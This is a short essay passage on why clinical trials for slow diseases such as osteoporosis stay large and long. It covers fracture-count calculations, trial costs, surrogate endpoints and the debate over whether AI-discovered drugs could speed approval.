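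Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is evidence that a good stand-in for the patient does not decide where research moves fastest. Researchers can imitate the disease unusually well in rats whose ovaries they have removed. Results in these rats predict patients' responses so reliably that 83.7 per cent of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. A trial has to wait until enough people break a bone, so it typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

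A much better drug would shorten that wait. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 31 / (ln h)² fractures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, with the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Here h is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. The trial needs about 247 fractures if the drug cuts them by 30 per cent, and about 65 if it halves them. If 2 per cent of patients on the comparison treatment break a bone each year, that means roughly 14,500 patient-years for the 30 per cent cut and about 4,300 for the halving.

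Amodei is right that stronger drugs can be tested in smaller or shorter trials. But 4,300 patients are still a lot to recruit, and a one-year trial can't show whether the benefit lasts for five years or whether harm appears in the third year. Teslo's objection is strongest for ageing and other slow conditions, where the result that matters may take decades to appear.

Faster feedback also attracts investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment than solid tumours. American regulators usually accept an early sign of benefit for blood cancers, such as a laboratory measurement, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. They accept such signs only about half the time for solid tumours. If AI produces many more promising drugs, companies may therefore test them first on diseases with quick results. Amodei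 worries that the approval system will be unable to keep up with so many drugs.

Regulators can speed up some of this by accepting more early signs that a treatment works, but each sign needs evidence that it predicts what happens to patients. Getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis took 12 years. Teslo blames trial data scattered across companies, weak incentives to pay for something that every competitor could use, and a slow, opaque approval process. AI could help analyse the data once companies shared them.
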